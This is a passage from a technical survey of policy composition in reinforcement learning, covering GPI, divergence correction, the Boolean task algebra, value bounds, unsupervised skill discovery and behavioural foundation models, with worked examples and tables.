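Successor features also describe a policy in one particular environment. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) tested a network that had learned them in four versions of a grid world but had no input describing how the environment responds to actions. When these dynamics varied, the network's action values had a mean error of 0.131, substantially higher than the error of a network with that input.

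Other agents can change the environment in the same way. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, prove that if the members of a team each apply GPI separately, the team can do worse than with any policy in the library. Suppose two robots can each turn left or right. If both go left, the first earns 3 and the second earns 1. If both go right, the first earns 1 and the second earns 3. If they split up, they earn nothing. The library holds "both left" and "both right", each worth 4 to the team. The first robot chooses left for its 3, the second chooses right for its 3, and the team gets 0, because each robot uses values that are correct only if its partner follows the same library policy. Zhao and Li show that the guarantee returns if the whole team switches together to one joint policy, but the team can then give different members different goals only if the library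 already contains a policy that does so.

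## Averages, maxima and logical combinations of value functions

Generalized policy improvement (GPI) needs the value of every old policy under the new reward, but a specialist trained in the ordinary way supplies only the optimal action values for its own task. Taking the average, maximum or minimum of these values requires no further training, but it gives the right values for the new task only in special problems. Averaging is a natural choice when the new reward is the average of two old ones, and the agent then takes the action with the highest average. A maximum or minimum may suit other tasks better.

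### Averaged values at a fork

Suppose an agent chooses between a fork and a shared option. At the fork, going left gives a reward of 1 in task one, and going right gives a reward of 1 in task two. The shared option gives 0.6 in both tasks. The new reward is the average of the two tasks' rewards, and there is no discounting.

| First choice | Optimal value, task one | Optimal value, task two | Average | True value for the new reward |
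|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shared option | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that follows the averaged values goes to the fork, where it earns 0.5 instead of the 0.6 available elsewhere. Task one's value of 1 is correct only if the agent then goes left, and task two's only if it goes right, but it can't do both.

The average of two tasks' optimal values is never lower than the optimal value for their averaged reward. This is because a policy's return for the averaged reward is the average of its returns on the two tasks, and neither return can exceed that task's optimum. In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, Hunt, Barreto and colleagues therefore call using this average as an estimate "compositional optimism". Haarnoja and colleagues had used it in 2018 with policies that take each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Averaging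 the values of such policies gives their geometric mixture.

GPI handles this example correctly, because the fork is worth only 0.5 under either old policy. It could still miss a shared option several steps away, as it missed the better path in the previous section.

### Divergence correction

Hunt and colleagues work out exactly how much to subtract from the average. Their agents maximise reward plus α times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over actions. If task one has weight b in the new reward, the optimal values are

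Q(s, a) = b·Q₁(s, a) + (1 − b)·Q₂(s, a) − C(s, a)

with the correction

C(s, a) = −α·γ·E[log Σ π₁(a′ | s′)^b · π₂(a′ | s′)^(1−b) · exp(−C(s′, a′)/α)]

The sum runs over the next actions a′, and the expectation is over the next state s′. If the two policies agree from then on, the sum is 1 and the correction is zero. If they disagree, the sum shrinks and the correction grows. Because C appears on both sides of the equation, a disagreement many steps ahead also lowers the value of the action that leads to it.

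At the fork, with α = 0.1 and equal weights, each specialist takes its own side with probability 0.99995. The sum is 0.0135, so the correction lowers the fork's value by 0.43, from 1 to 0.57. This value is the true reward of 0.5 plus an entropy bonus of 0.07 for choosing a side at random. The probability of taking the shared option rises from 2% to 58%, and it approaches 100% as α shrinks.

The correction is itself a kind of value function, so it has to be learned. For each pair of policies, Hunt and colleagues train a network that takes the state, the action and b as inputs, using the experience recorded while training the specialists. This training uses the specialists' policies but no rewards, whereas successor features require a record of every task's reward at every step. Combining more than two tasks makes the correction much harder to estimate.

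A version that takes less computation learns the correction only for b = 1/2 and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b), a factor derived from Gaussian policies with equal variances. At the fork with b = 1/4, this gives a correction of 0.32 instead of the true 0.25, so the fork's value is estimated as 0.68 instead of 0.75. Hunt and colleagues also tried taking the larger of this estimate and the GPI value, which can never be too high. Here the GPI value is 0.75, so the combination is almost exactly right.

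The first comparison of the methods used an 8 × 8 grid. Averaging did well when the tasks were compatible, such as going left and going up, but when one task was on the left and the other on the right, the agent failed to settle on a direction. GPI did well in the second case but not the first. Both methods did poorly on "tricky" tasks, where one region gave rewards of (1, 0) for the two tasks, another gave (0, 1), and a third gave (0.75, 0.75). Divergence correction did well in all three cases.

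The tricky tasks gave similar results with continuous actions. With a simulated point mass and a five-jointed arm, divergence correction found the shared region, while GPI and averaging mostly did not. With a simulated ant, both GPI and divergence correction almost always reached it. A network trained directly on every blend of the two rewards, an alternative to learning a correction, did well with the point mass but did not learn a good policy for the ant. Without the shared region, averaging sent the ant between the two targets, much as averaged scores steer a vehicle into an obstacle.

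### When "either goal" is exact

Some problems need no correction. Suppose that several tasks end at the same set of goals and differ only in what the goals pay. Suppose also that actions have certain outcomes, there is no discounting, and the agent pays a KL penalty with coefficient α for departing from a reference policy π₀. Writing z(s) for exp(V(s)/α), where V is the optimal value of a state, gives

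z(s) = Σ π₀(a | s) · exp(r(s, a)/α) · z(s′)

where the sum is over actions and s′ is the state that action a leads to. This equation is linear in z, and it is the same for every task except at the goals. If the exponentiated goal rewards of a new task are a weighted sum of the old ones, then z is the same weighted sum in every state, and

V = α·log(w₁·exp(V₁/α) + w₂·exp(V₂/α))

With equal weights and α = 0.1, a goal that has a reward of 1 in one task and 0 in the other has a reward of 0.93 in the new task. This reward approaches 1 as α approaches zero. In the limit, the new task is to reach a goal rewarded in either old task, and its value is the larger of the two old values.

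*A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) traces this kind of composition to Todorov's 2009 work on linearly solvable problems, where the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly and is penalised for departing from their default values. Van Niekerk and colleagues later extended it to entropy-regularised and ordinary reinforcement learning. The proof above would fail with discounting, because discounting raises z(s′) to the power γ. It would also fail with random outcomes that the agent cannot influence, because the agent's value would then depend on the average of log z rather than of z.

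### The Boolean task algebra

Composing value functions to satisfy both of two tasks is harder than composing them to satisfy either one. Suppose goal A is one step to the agent's left, goal C is one step to its right, and goal B is five steps up. Each step gives a reward of −0.1. The agent can walk through a goal or stop there, and stopping gives a reward of 2 at an acceptable goal and 0 elsewhere. Task one accepts A or B, and task two accepts B or C, so only B satisfies both.

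Ordinary action values cannot identify B. Going left is worth 1.9 in task one and 1.7 in task two, where the agent would turn round and walk to C. Going right is worth 1.7 in task one and 1.9 in task two. Going up is worth 1.7 in both, because the best plan after that step is to come back down. The minimum of the two values is therefore 1.7 for every direction, and none of these numbers depends on how far away B is.

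Nangue Tasse and colleagues solve this with extended action values, which have the goal as an additional input. Q(s, g, a) is the value of taking action a and then heading for goal g, with a very large penalty for ending at any other goal. The combination rules are

- task one and task two: the smaller of Q₁ and Q₂
- task one or task two: the larger of Q₁ and Q₂
- not task one: Qall + Qnone − Q₁

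Here Qall belongs to the task in which every goal is acceptable, and Qnone to the task in which none is. The agent then takes the action with the highest value for any goal. In the example, the values for heading straight to each goal are:

| Goal | Task one | Task two | One and two | One or two | Not one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
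| C | −0.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The rules are exact because every entry is the reward collected along the route, which is the same in all tasks, plus the reward at the goal. Taking a minimum or a maximum therefore affects only the goal reward. "Not" also leaves the route reward unchanged, because it is added twice and subtracted once.

In a grid with four rooms and a goal in each, an agent that has learned two tasks ("either top room" and "either left room") can solve all 16 possible tasks. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained an agent on images from a simple video game to collect blue objects and to collect squares. Without further learning, it could collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both.

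Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that the method does not need even two well-chosen base tasks. When a goal can have only two possible rewards, a task's values for that goal are those of Qall if the task accepts the goal and those of Qnone if it does not. Learning these two functions is therefore enough for any number of goals, and composing a task amounts to listing the goals it accepts. In their experiments, training additional base tasks did not improve the final policies.

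Forty goals allow about a trillion different tasks, but in every task the agent takes the best route from its starting point to one of those 40 goals. The algebra determines which goal the agent goes to, but it cannot make the agent visit two goals in a row or take a different route to one of them.

### What each assumption is for

The tasks must share their dynamics, because otherwise the penalties along a route differ between tasks and no longer cancel. If a door is open in one task and locked in another, an agent that follows the maximum of the value functions can choose a route through the locked door.

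The proof also requires actions with deterministic outcomes. Suppose a "jump" action lands the agent in B or C with equal probability and ends the run. For a task that accepts both, jumping always succeeds. But its extended value for B includes a 50% chance of the large penalty for ending at C, and its extended value for C includes a 50% chance of the penalty for ending at B. Both values are very low, so the composed policy does not choose to jump. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that with random outcomes, every non-empty set of acceptable goals may need a different best action, and 16 goals give 65,535 such sets.

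Measured losses have been smaller. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that composed policies stayed optimal or very close to it when moves in the four-room grid sometimes slipped in the wrong direction. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof varied the chance of slipping from 0 to 50% in a grid with 16 goals, and found that the policies were close to optimal when slips were rare but fell further below the optimum as slips became more common. These grids may be an easy test, because an agent stops at a goal by choosing to stay there, and that action never slips.

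If tasks can differ only in their goal rewards, they can't include instructions about the route. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a truck that should avoid certain neighbourhoods only when it carries hazardous material. They add penalties for entering unwanted regions on the way to a goal. If each penalty is larger than the reward lost by taking the longest detour, the agent always prefers the detour.

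One version of Leahy and colleagues' method treats all unwanted regions alike and enters as few as possible, and the rules for "and", "or" and "not" still hold. Another version gives priority to avoiding particular regions. In that version, combining separately trained "avoid" tasks can trap the agent in an endless loop, because the best path that avoids two regions may not be the best path for avoiding either one, so neither set of values contains it. To restore the guarantee, they either allow only one "avoid" policy at a time, which may cover several regions, or store more paths for each goal.

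### Bounds for general combinations

Outside these special cases, the combined values can still serve as bounds. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) gives bounds that allow for discounting, random outcomes and rewards that differ in every state. The table applies four of these bounds to the fork.

| New reward at each step | Bound on the new optimal value | Bound at the fork | True value at the fork |
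|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of r₁ and r₂ | At least the larger of Q₁ and Q₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller of r₁ and r₂ | At most the smaller of Q₁ and Q₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Average of r₁ and r₂ | At most the average of Q₁ and Q₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| −r₁ | At least −Q₁ | −1 | 0 |

The bound for the larger reward holds because an agent can follow either specialist and earn at least what that specialist earned on its own task. The bound for the smaller reward holds because no policy can earn more under that reward than it would on either task alone. The two upper bounds have the same weakness as in the fork example, since each is computed as if the agent could later make a different choice for each task.

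Adamczyk and colleagues also bound the error using the optimal value of an auxiliary task. For averaged rewards, the auxiliary reward for an action is its averaged value, minus its averaged immediate reward, minus γ times the expected highest averaged value in the next state. At the fork this is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which recovers the true value exactly. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) starts from the more general fact that the difference between the true optimal values and any estimate of them is the optimal value function of another task.

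Solving the auxiliary task may take as much work as solving the new one. Dividing the largest auxiliary reward by 1 − γ gives a quicker bound, but it can be very loose. With γ = 0.9, the auxiliary reward at the fork is 0.45 and the quick bound on the error is 4.5, although no return in the example exceeds 1.

The simple bounds may be more useful for speeding up training. Adamczyk and colleagues trained an agent to reach either the left side or the bottom of a 6 × 6 grid, starting from solutions to each task separately. Penalising value estimates that fell below the known lower bound eliminated these violations fastest, and fewer violations generally went with higher returns during training. The task was easy, though, because either old policy already solved it.

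### Soft values in language models

The fork also explains an error in mixing language models. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, set out the exact next-token rule for a policy trained with a KL penalty:

π⋆(next token | text so far) ∝ π₀(next token | text so far) · Z

Here Z, the soft value of the text including the new token, is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's continuations of that text, so β·log Z is the regularised value from the first section. The rule adds log Z to the reference policy's logit for each token.

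For a sum of two rewards, Z is the average of exp(r₁/β)·exp(r₂/β). The average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages, so adding log Z₁ and log Z₂ gives the wrong logit whenever the two rewards are correlated across continuations.

The two-token responses from the section on mixing probabilities show the size of the error. At β = 1, the opposite rewards that follow a first token of 1 are +1.1 and −1.1. For that token, Z is 5/3 under each reward, so log Z is 0.51 for both. The average of the two logarithms is also 0.51, but the correct log Z for the averaged reward is zero, so the token-by-token product has an error of 0.51. Divergence correction would remove this error by subtracting −log 0.6, which is 0.51.

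*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the value of a partial response as its expected reward if the reference policy writes the rest. All the expectations are then taken under the same policy, so the value for a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of the values. In the example, these values are zero after either first token, both for the averaged reward and for each reward separately. Zero is correct for the averaged reward, but the separate values leave out what a specialist gains by choosing the second token well.

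The standard way to use several value models, as *Merge and Guide* describes it, is to add their scores with the user's weights and multiply each token's probability by the exponential of the sum. The sum is accurate if the models all predict expected reward under the same fixed policy, but too high if each predicts what its own best policy would achieve. To save computation, *Merge and Guide* averages the value models' parameters and runs only the merged model.

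Soft values are also hard to estimate from samples. Suppose one continuation in a thousand earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. At β = 0.1, Z is about 23, almost all of it from that one continuation. A sample of 100 continuations misses it 90% of the time, and the estimate of Z is then 1.

### How the library and its data limit composition

The rules so far assume that the specialists' values are known for every state and action. In *LEVER*, Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia (2026) study what an agent can do with only a stored library of policies and no new data. Their system splits a written task description into subtasks, finds matching policies, adds up their action values and uses a learned predictor to choose among the resulting policies.

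This method adds values only for state-action pairs recorded for every selected policy, so each additional policy can shrink the set of usable actions. If three policies had each recorded an independent 90% of the pairs, their combination could use only 73%. It cannot choose an action outside this set, even if that action is the best one for the new task.

The tests used 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 grids with rewards for reaching the exit, collecting gold, avoiding hazards and pulling a lever. With a discount factor of 0, the combined policies earned about as much as policies trained from scratch on the summed reward, and sometimes more. Adding values is exact in this case because an action's value is just its immediate reward and does not depend on later choices. However, the policies trained from scratch also used a discount factor of 0, so the comparison does not show that composition can replace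 training that accounts for later rewards. The combined policies did worse when the library's policies were trained with a discount factor of 0.99.

For policies based on deep networks, Vitenko and colleagues choose the action with the highest value across the selected networks and call this generalized policy improvement (GPI). But each network estimates values for the reward it was trained on, so the GPI guarantee does not apply. The combined policies were competitive with training from scratch but consistently performed worse than the best policy in the library.

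Widening the library search to keep three candidates for each subtask achieved most of the possible gain on the grids, but trying every combination often took longer than training a new policy.

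## Skills discovered without a reward

The methods described so far combine policies trained for particular rewards. A network conditioned on a latent code can learn many behaviours before anyone has chosen a reward. Training pushes different codes towards different behaviours, called skills. Which skills the network learns depends on how the training objective defines a difference between behaviours.

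### How a code acquires a behaviour

The classic objective is the mutual information between the code z and the states s that the agent visits:

I(s; z) = H(z) − H(z | s)

H(z) is an observer's uncertainty about the code before seeing a state, and H(z | s) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing one. With 50 equally likely codes, the mutual information is log 50 ≈ 3.9 if no two codes ever lead to the same state, and 0 if all codes produce the same behaviour.

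Computing H(z | s) exactly would require knowing how often each code leads to each state. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, train a second network, the discriminator, to guess the code from the current state. Their method, DIAYN, draws a code at the start of each episode, keeps it until the end, and rewards the policy at every step with

log q(z | s) − log p(z)

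Here q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the true code, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. With 50 codes, the reward is 0 when the discriminator can only guess and 3.9 when it is certain. The discriminator learns to tell the codes apart while the policy learns to visit states that make this easy. DIAYN also rewards random actions, which drives the skills further apart because an agent acting randomly near another skill's states would soon stray into them.

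DIAYN keeps all codes equally likely throughout training. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, instead learned the distribution over codes, p(z). It drew the most distinctive codes more often, so only those kept improving. When Eysenbach and colleagues learned p(z) in this way, the effective number of skills fell by a factor of ten.

Some codes made a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah run forwards or backwards at various speeds, while others made it flip or fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk in many different arcs, but no code made it walk in a straight line. The discriminator can also pick the code that best matches a demonstration. This worked for standing upright, flipping and falling on the face, but not for a handstand.

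The same idea works for text: *UpSkill* (2026) uses mutual information to train language models to give more varied answers.

### Which vertices the skills cover

Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) use geometry to analyse which points of the occupancy polytope this kind of training finds. They leave out the reward for random actions, allow any number of codes and let p(z) vary. The mutual information equals the average KL divergence of each skill's state shares from the average across all skills. Maximising it therefore pushes the skills as far from that average as possible.

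This puts every skill at a vertex. If a skill were elsewhere in the polytope, its state shares would be a weighted average of those at several vertices. Training could then replace it with one skill at each of these vertices, dividing its probability between them according to the weights. The overall average would not change, but the states would give more information about the code. Every vertex is optimal for some reward, so every learned skill is too.

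The number of distinct skills is limited because all of them must have the same divergence from the average. If one were further away than the others, drawing it more often would raise the mutual information. With |S| states, the average has |S| − 1 free numbers, and the common divergence is one more unknown. Each skill adds an equation, so |S| skills are enough to determine all the unknowns. Unless another skill happens to have exactly the same divergence, there are at most |S| distinct skills, and any further codes are copies. The polytope can have up to |A|^|S| vertices, where |A| is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, it can have more than a million vertices, but at most ten of them are skills.

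Even |S| skills may be more than training finds. In the three-state example from the first section, the agent could stay in A or move permanently to B or C, and maximising mutual information finds all three behaviours. Now suppose that A is slippery, so that an agent trying to stay there slides into B or C with a probability of 5% each at every step. At γ = 0.9, the shares are:

| Policy | Share in A | Share in B | Share in C | Divergence from (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) |
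|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to stay | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Go to B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Go to C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.62 |

The point (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) is the average of the last two policies. "Try to stay" is still a vertex, but it is closer to this average than the other two are, so the best p(z) gives it zero probability. Drawing all three policies equally often would lower the mutual information from 0.62 to 0.52.

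Adding codes does not help. With three equally likely codes, using the third for a second copy of "go to B" gives 0.57, which is still better than using it for a policy that tries to stay. If a user later sets a reward of 1 for each step in A, each learned skill has a value of 1, while the policy that training left out has a value of 5.3.

Letting the observer see actions as well as states may not solve the problem either. In another three-state example, Eysenbach and colleagues found that this version covered three of the six vertices, the same number as the original objective.

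DIAYN rewards random actions, so it can also settle on points that are not vertices. In a large grid with two codes, a nearly optimal solution assigns half of the squares to each code, and the policy for each code moves randomly and evenly over its half.

### The average skill as a starting point

Maximising mutual information also finds the average over the skills whose divergence from the furthest achievable policy is as small as possible. In the slippery example, no policy has a divergence of more than 0.62 from this average. By comparison, "go to B" has a divergence of 1.04 from "try to stay", and "go to C" has an infinite divergence from "go to B", because "go to B" never visits C.

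Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this average is the best starting point if an adversary chooses the reward and the cost of adapting is

average reward lost compared with the optimal policy + KL(adapted shares ‖ starting shares)

The agent can always adapt all the way to the optimal policy. It then loses no reward, and its total loss is just the divergence, which is never more than that of the furthest policy. The adversary can make the loss that large by setting the reward in each state to the logarithm of the furthest policy's share divided by the starting share. The best starting point therefore minimizes the largest divergence.

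This guarantee applies to the worst reward rather than a typical one, and it assumes a fixed trade-off between reward and divergence. It also assumes that the agent can change its state shares directly. A real agent has to explore, estimate the effect of its actions and adjust network parameters, none of which is included in the theorem.

The DIAYN fine-tuning experiments instead started from the single skill with the highest reward on the new task. This sped up learning on all three simulated robots, not counting the steps spent learning the skills.

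### Keeping one code or switching between them

Drawing a code once per episode gives a mixture of whole behaviours, so its expected return under any reward cannot exceed that of the best skill for that reward. In the slippery example, every such mixture has a share of 0.1 in A.

A higher-level controller can reach more behaviours by changing the code during an episode, because it can choose which skill acts in each state. With one skill that always steps left and another that always steps right, it could collect both the apple and the berry from the GPI example, which no single code would do. But switching doesn't help in the slippery example, because both skills leave A immediately.

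The controller usually has to learn from the new reward, while the skills stay frozen. In the DIAYN experiments, the controller chose a new code every 10 steps for HalfCheetah, which had to jump hurdles, and every 100 steps for the ant, which had to visit five waypoints in order. This controller did better on both tasks than several standard methods without skills. The ant's results improved further when the discriminator received only its centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where the body went.

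*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes Wayfarer, a system that learns the skills and the controller together, so the task influences which skills it discovers. Eysenbach and colleagues had argued against joint training because the controller does not select bad skills, so those skills get no reward signal to improve. Joint training makes more sense when the task is known, and separate training when the skills have to serve tasks not yet specified.

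### Rewarding distance

Mutual information measures whether an observer can tell skills apart, but not how different they are. A robot could hold its elbow at 50 slightly different angles and achieve the maximum without taking a step. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, therefore reward distance, measured by the number of steps needed to get from one state to another. Their reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

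(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Here φ is a learned map that places each state at a point in a small space, and the code z gives a direction in that space. If two states are one step apart, φ must place them within a distance of 1 of each other. When the rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is (φ(last state) − φ(first state)) · z.

The policy therefore learns to travel as far as it can in the direction set by each code. If z has length 1, moving to an elbow position five steps away earns at most 5, however easy that position is to recognise, while walking away for 200 steps can earn up to 200. A movement that ends where it began, such as a complete wave of the arm, earns nothing. The reward also favours moving as fast as possible, which *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) notes may be undesirable.

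In tests on five simulated environments, METRA was the only method to discover varied ways of moving for a quadruped and a humanoid whose only input was camera images. With a discrete set of codes, it also learned backflips and static poses.

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim that METRA succeeds because it abandons mutual information. They show that METRA trains its map on something close to a standard lower bound on mutual information, and trains its policy without a part of that bound that discourages exploration. Their simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), performed about as well as METRA on most tasks. CSF can use successor features because METRA's reward is a weighted sum of the changes in φ, with the code as the weights. When they restored the missing part, so that the policy maximised only mutual information, CSF failed to discover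 skills. Both groups therefore find that mutual information alone gives poor coverage.

### Tests of coverage

Open ground is an easy test because a robot can walk equally far in every direction. *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used mazes, where DIAYN struggled to get past the first corner. The paper's method, RSD, spends more training on codes whose performance is still improving. RSD covered more of the mazes than METRA did, but less of an open field.

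The agents were also given goals to reach without further training. METRA can head for a goal by setting its code to the direction from the agent's position on the map to the goal's position. The table gives success rates in two large mazes of similar shape.

| Method | Point mass | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 13.0% | 4.3% |
| METRA, one code per episode | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| METRA, code recomputed at every step | 78.2% | 43.5% |
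| RSD | 81.1% | 50.7% |

Recomputing the code more than doubled METRA's success with the point mass, where the only difficulty is finding the way. It did not raise the ant's success rate, although the ant's average final distance from the goal fell from 9.9 to 6.8. RSD's codes represent destinations instead of directions, so RSD can use one code for the whole route.

Skills that cover a lot of ground from one starting point may not work from others. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) introduces GenDa, an extension of METRA. The researchers measured coverage by running 48 episodes with random codes and counting the different squares of ground the robot visited. They then froze the skills and trained a controller to use them to reach random goals. The next table gives the controller's success rates for robots that observe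 their state directly.

| Robot and starting point | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, fixed start | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| Humanoid, random start | 8% | 4% | 68% |
| Quadruped, fixed start | 50% | 81% | 78% |
| Quadruped, random start | 1% | 4% | 35% |

The METRA policy had learned to rely on its absolute position, so the same code produced different paths from different starting points. GenDa hides from the policy whatever the map φ already records, which is mostly information about location. On the standard coverage measure, a quadruped with camera input scored almost the same with this change (331) as without it (335). Against unfamiliar backgrounds with colour gradients, coverage fell to 206 with the change and 78 without it. GenDa still favours large movements over the small, precise ones needed to handle objects.

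### Codes in between

DIAYN's codes are separate categories, so the network is never trained on a blend of two codes, and the objective does not determine how it responds to one. METRA's continuous codes cover every direction, so training includes the intermediate ones. On open ground, a code between "north" and "east" should therefore lead north-east. However, the midpoint of two opposite codes is zero, which does not specify a direction.

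Even a valid intermediate code may not produce an intermediate behaviour. Once the map φ is fixed, each code defines an ordinary reward, and some vertex is optimal for it. As the code turns gradually, the best behaviour may stay the same and then change abruptly. For example, where a wall separates two corridors, the agent takes the left one for some codes and the right one for others, but no code produces a path between them.

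Tying codes to demonstrations gives more control over the behaviours that codes between them produce. This matters most for complex bodies, because random exploration rarely finds a useful movement. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) used a humanoid with 69 action dimensions. METRA's skills moved its arms, legs and head independently and haphazardly. Their own method, RGSD, first gives each of 20 recorded motions its own direction on a sphere. It then trains one policy to imitate a recording when the code points in that recording's direction, and to learn new, distinguishable skills for random codes elsewhere on the sphere.

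Codes close to those for running, sidestepping, walking backwards and punching produced recognisable variations of those motions. This is good evidence that small changes to a code can give sensible behaviour. It is weaker evidence that a code halfway between running and punching would do so, because that code would have to combine two quite different movements.

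## Networks steered by a reward vector or preference weights

A skill learned without a reward is useful for a new task only if someone can find the code that produces it. With DIAYN, this means trying the skills one by one. Behavioural foundation models also train without a task reward, but they come with a formula that turns a new reward into a code. Some language models need no formula, because their code is the list of weights a user gives to a few known rewards.

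### From a reward to a code

A behavioural foundation model maps each state to a vector of d features, φ(s), and has a policy network that takes a code z of the same length. Each code defines a reward φ(s)·z, and the policy π_z is trained to be optimal for that reward. Successor features use the same kind of linear reward, but here a single network replaces the library of policies and the model learns its own features.

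Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced forward-backward (FB) representations, which learn the features and the policies together. They are based on the successor measure M(s′ | s, a), the expected discounted number of future visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. For the policy π_z, two networks F and B approximate it as

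M(s′ | s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is the share of state s′ in the training data. The forward network F describes where the agent will go, and the backward network B describes each state as a destination. In every state, π_z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.

Training needs only recorded transitions and alternates between two steps. The first adjusts F and B so that the visits predicted from a state match the next state plus γ times the visits predicted from there. The second draws random codes and moves each code's policy towards actions with a higher F·z. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this "pseudo reward-free" because every code drawn in training stands for a reward.

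The action value for a new reward r is the sum of the predicted visits times the reward in each state:

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ(s′)·r(s′)·B(s′)

The sum on the right is the average of reward times B over the data. It does not depend on the policy, so we can compute it in one pass over the data. If we use this average, z_r, as the code, the action value of π_z_r for the new reward is F(s, a, z_r)·z_r, which this policy already maximises in every state. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own action values is optimal, so no search is necessary.

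This argument is exact only if the product of F and B is exact. Touati and Ollivier show that an exact product exists in a finite problem if d is larger than the number of state-action pairs. With 100 states and four actions, d would have to be more than 400. A robot has far too many states for that, so practical models compress them.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a simpler version that learns F and B only for the policy that collected the data, then derives the steered policies from F and B. This performs one round of policy improvement, so it could miss a path such as "a, then b" in the two-step example on GPI.

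### Rewards that the projection erases

If φ is a suitably rescaled B, the formula for z_r is a least-squares fit that gives the code z for which φ(s)·z is closest to the reward on average over the data. If the reward lies in the span of the features φ, the fit is exact and a perfectly trained network returns an optimal policy. Otherwise, the fit keeps only the reward's projection onto that span. PoEM fits a similar regression, with log-ratios in place of state features.

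Suppose three states have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), and the reward is 0 in state one, 1 in state two and −1 in state three. States two and three have the same features, so any code gives them the same fitted reward. If the data contain all three states equally often, the best fit to 1 and −1 is their average, 0. The code is therefore (0, 0), which omits the instruction to visit state two and avoid state three and gives every action the same score.

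Uneven data would make the fitted reward misleading instead of zero. If state two appears three times as often as state three, the fitted reward for both is 0.5, which favours visiting both. If state three is three times as common, it is −0.5, which favours avoiding both. Many models also rescale every code to a fixed length. With 51 samples of state two and 49 of state three, the fitted reward is only 0.02, but rescaling turns this chance imbalance into a full-strength preference for both states.

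The network can still contain the right behaviour. Suppose the agent starts in state one and stays in state two or three once it gets there. Moves to state two always succeed, while moves to state three fail half the time. The policy for the code (0, 1) then goes to state two, because both states give the same fitted reward and state two is faster to reach. This is the best policy for the true reward, so the network contains it, but the projection does not find it.

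If the two success rates are swapped, codes that favour states two and three lead to state three, and codes that favour state one keep the agent where it is. No code leads reliably to state two, so a better way of choosing codes would not help.

Training can unintentionally shrink the span. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) learned features by predicting the next state's features from the current state's features and the action. This prediction would be perfect if every state had the same features, but the features would then be useless. Standard safeguards kept the features from collapsing completely, but they still became more alike across states during training. The researchers added a penalty that pushes the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ towards the identity matrix, which keeps the features varied.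 With this penalty, their simple method matched or beat more complicated ones, and it still worked on data that covered few of the possible states and actions, where earlier methods did poorly.

### Searching for a better code

In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues tested whether trained networks contain better policies than those the projection returns. They froze the network and changed only the code, starting from z_r and using a little experience with the true reward. A code has at most hundreds of numbers, while the policy network has millions of parameters.

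Their first method, ReLA, splits the true action value into two parts:

Q for r = Q for the projected reward + Q for the remainder r − φ·z_r

The frozen model already supplies the first part, and a small new network learns the second. The code then moves in the direction that raises the total. The other method, LoLA, runs several codes near the current one for 100 or 250 steps each and shifts towards those that produced more reward. It has to restart the simulator from chosen states, which a physical robot usually can't do.

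The tests covered 64 tasks and four kinds of behavioural foundation model. After 20 episodes, LoLA improved on the projected code by about 10% on simpler simulated bodies and about 40% on a humanoid with 45 tasks. It was the only method that improved steadily everywhere. Fine-tuning the whole policy network made performance drop sharply at first, and on the humanoid it destroyed the existing behaviour within a few steps.

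Another experiment separated two causes of the loss. The researchers searched for codes from scratch over three million training steps, using either the true reward or the projected one. With the projected reward, a search on the original data found better policies than π_z_r, so π_z_r was not fully optimal for the reward it had trained on. Searching with the true reward gave consistently better results than searching with the projected one, so the projection had also lost useful information.

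### Better codes without new experience

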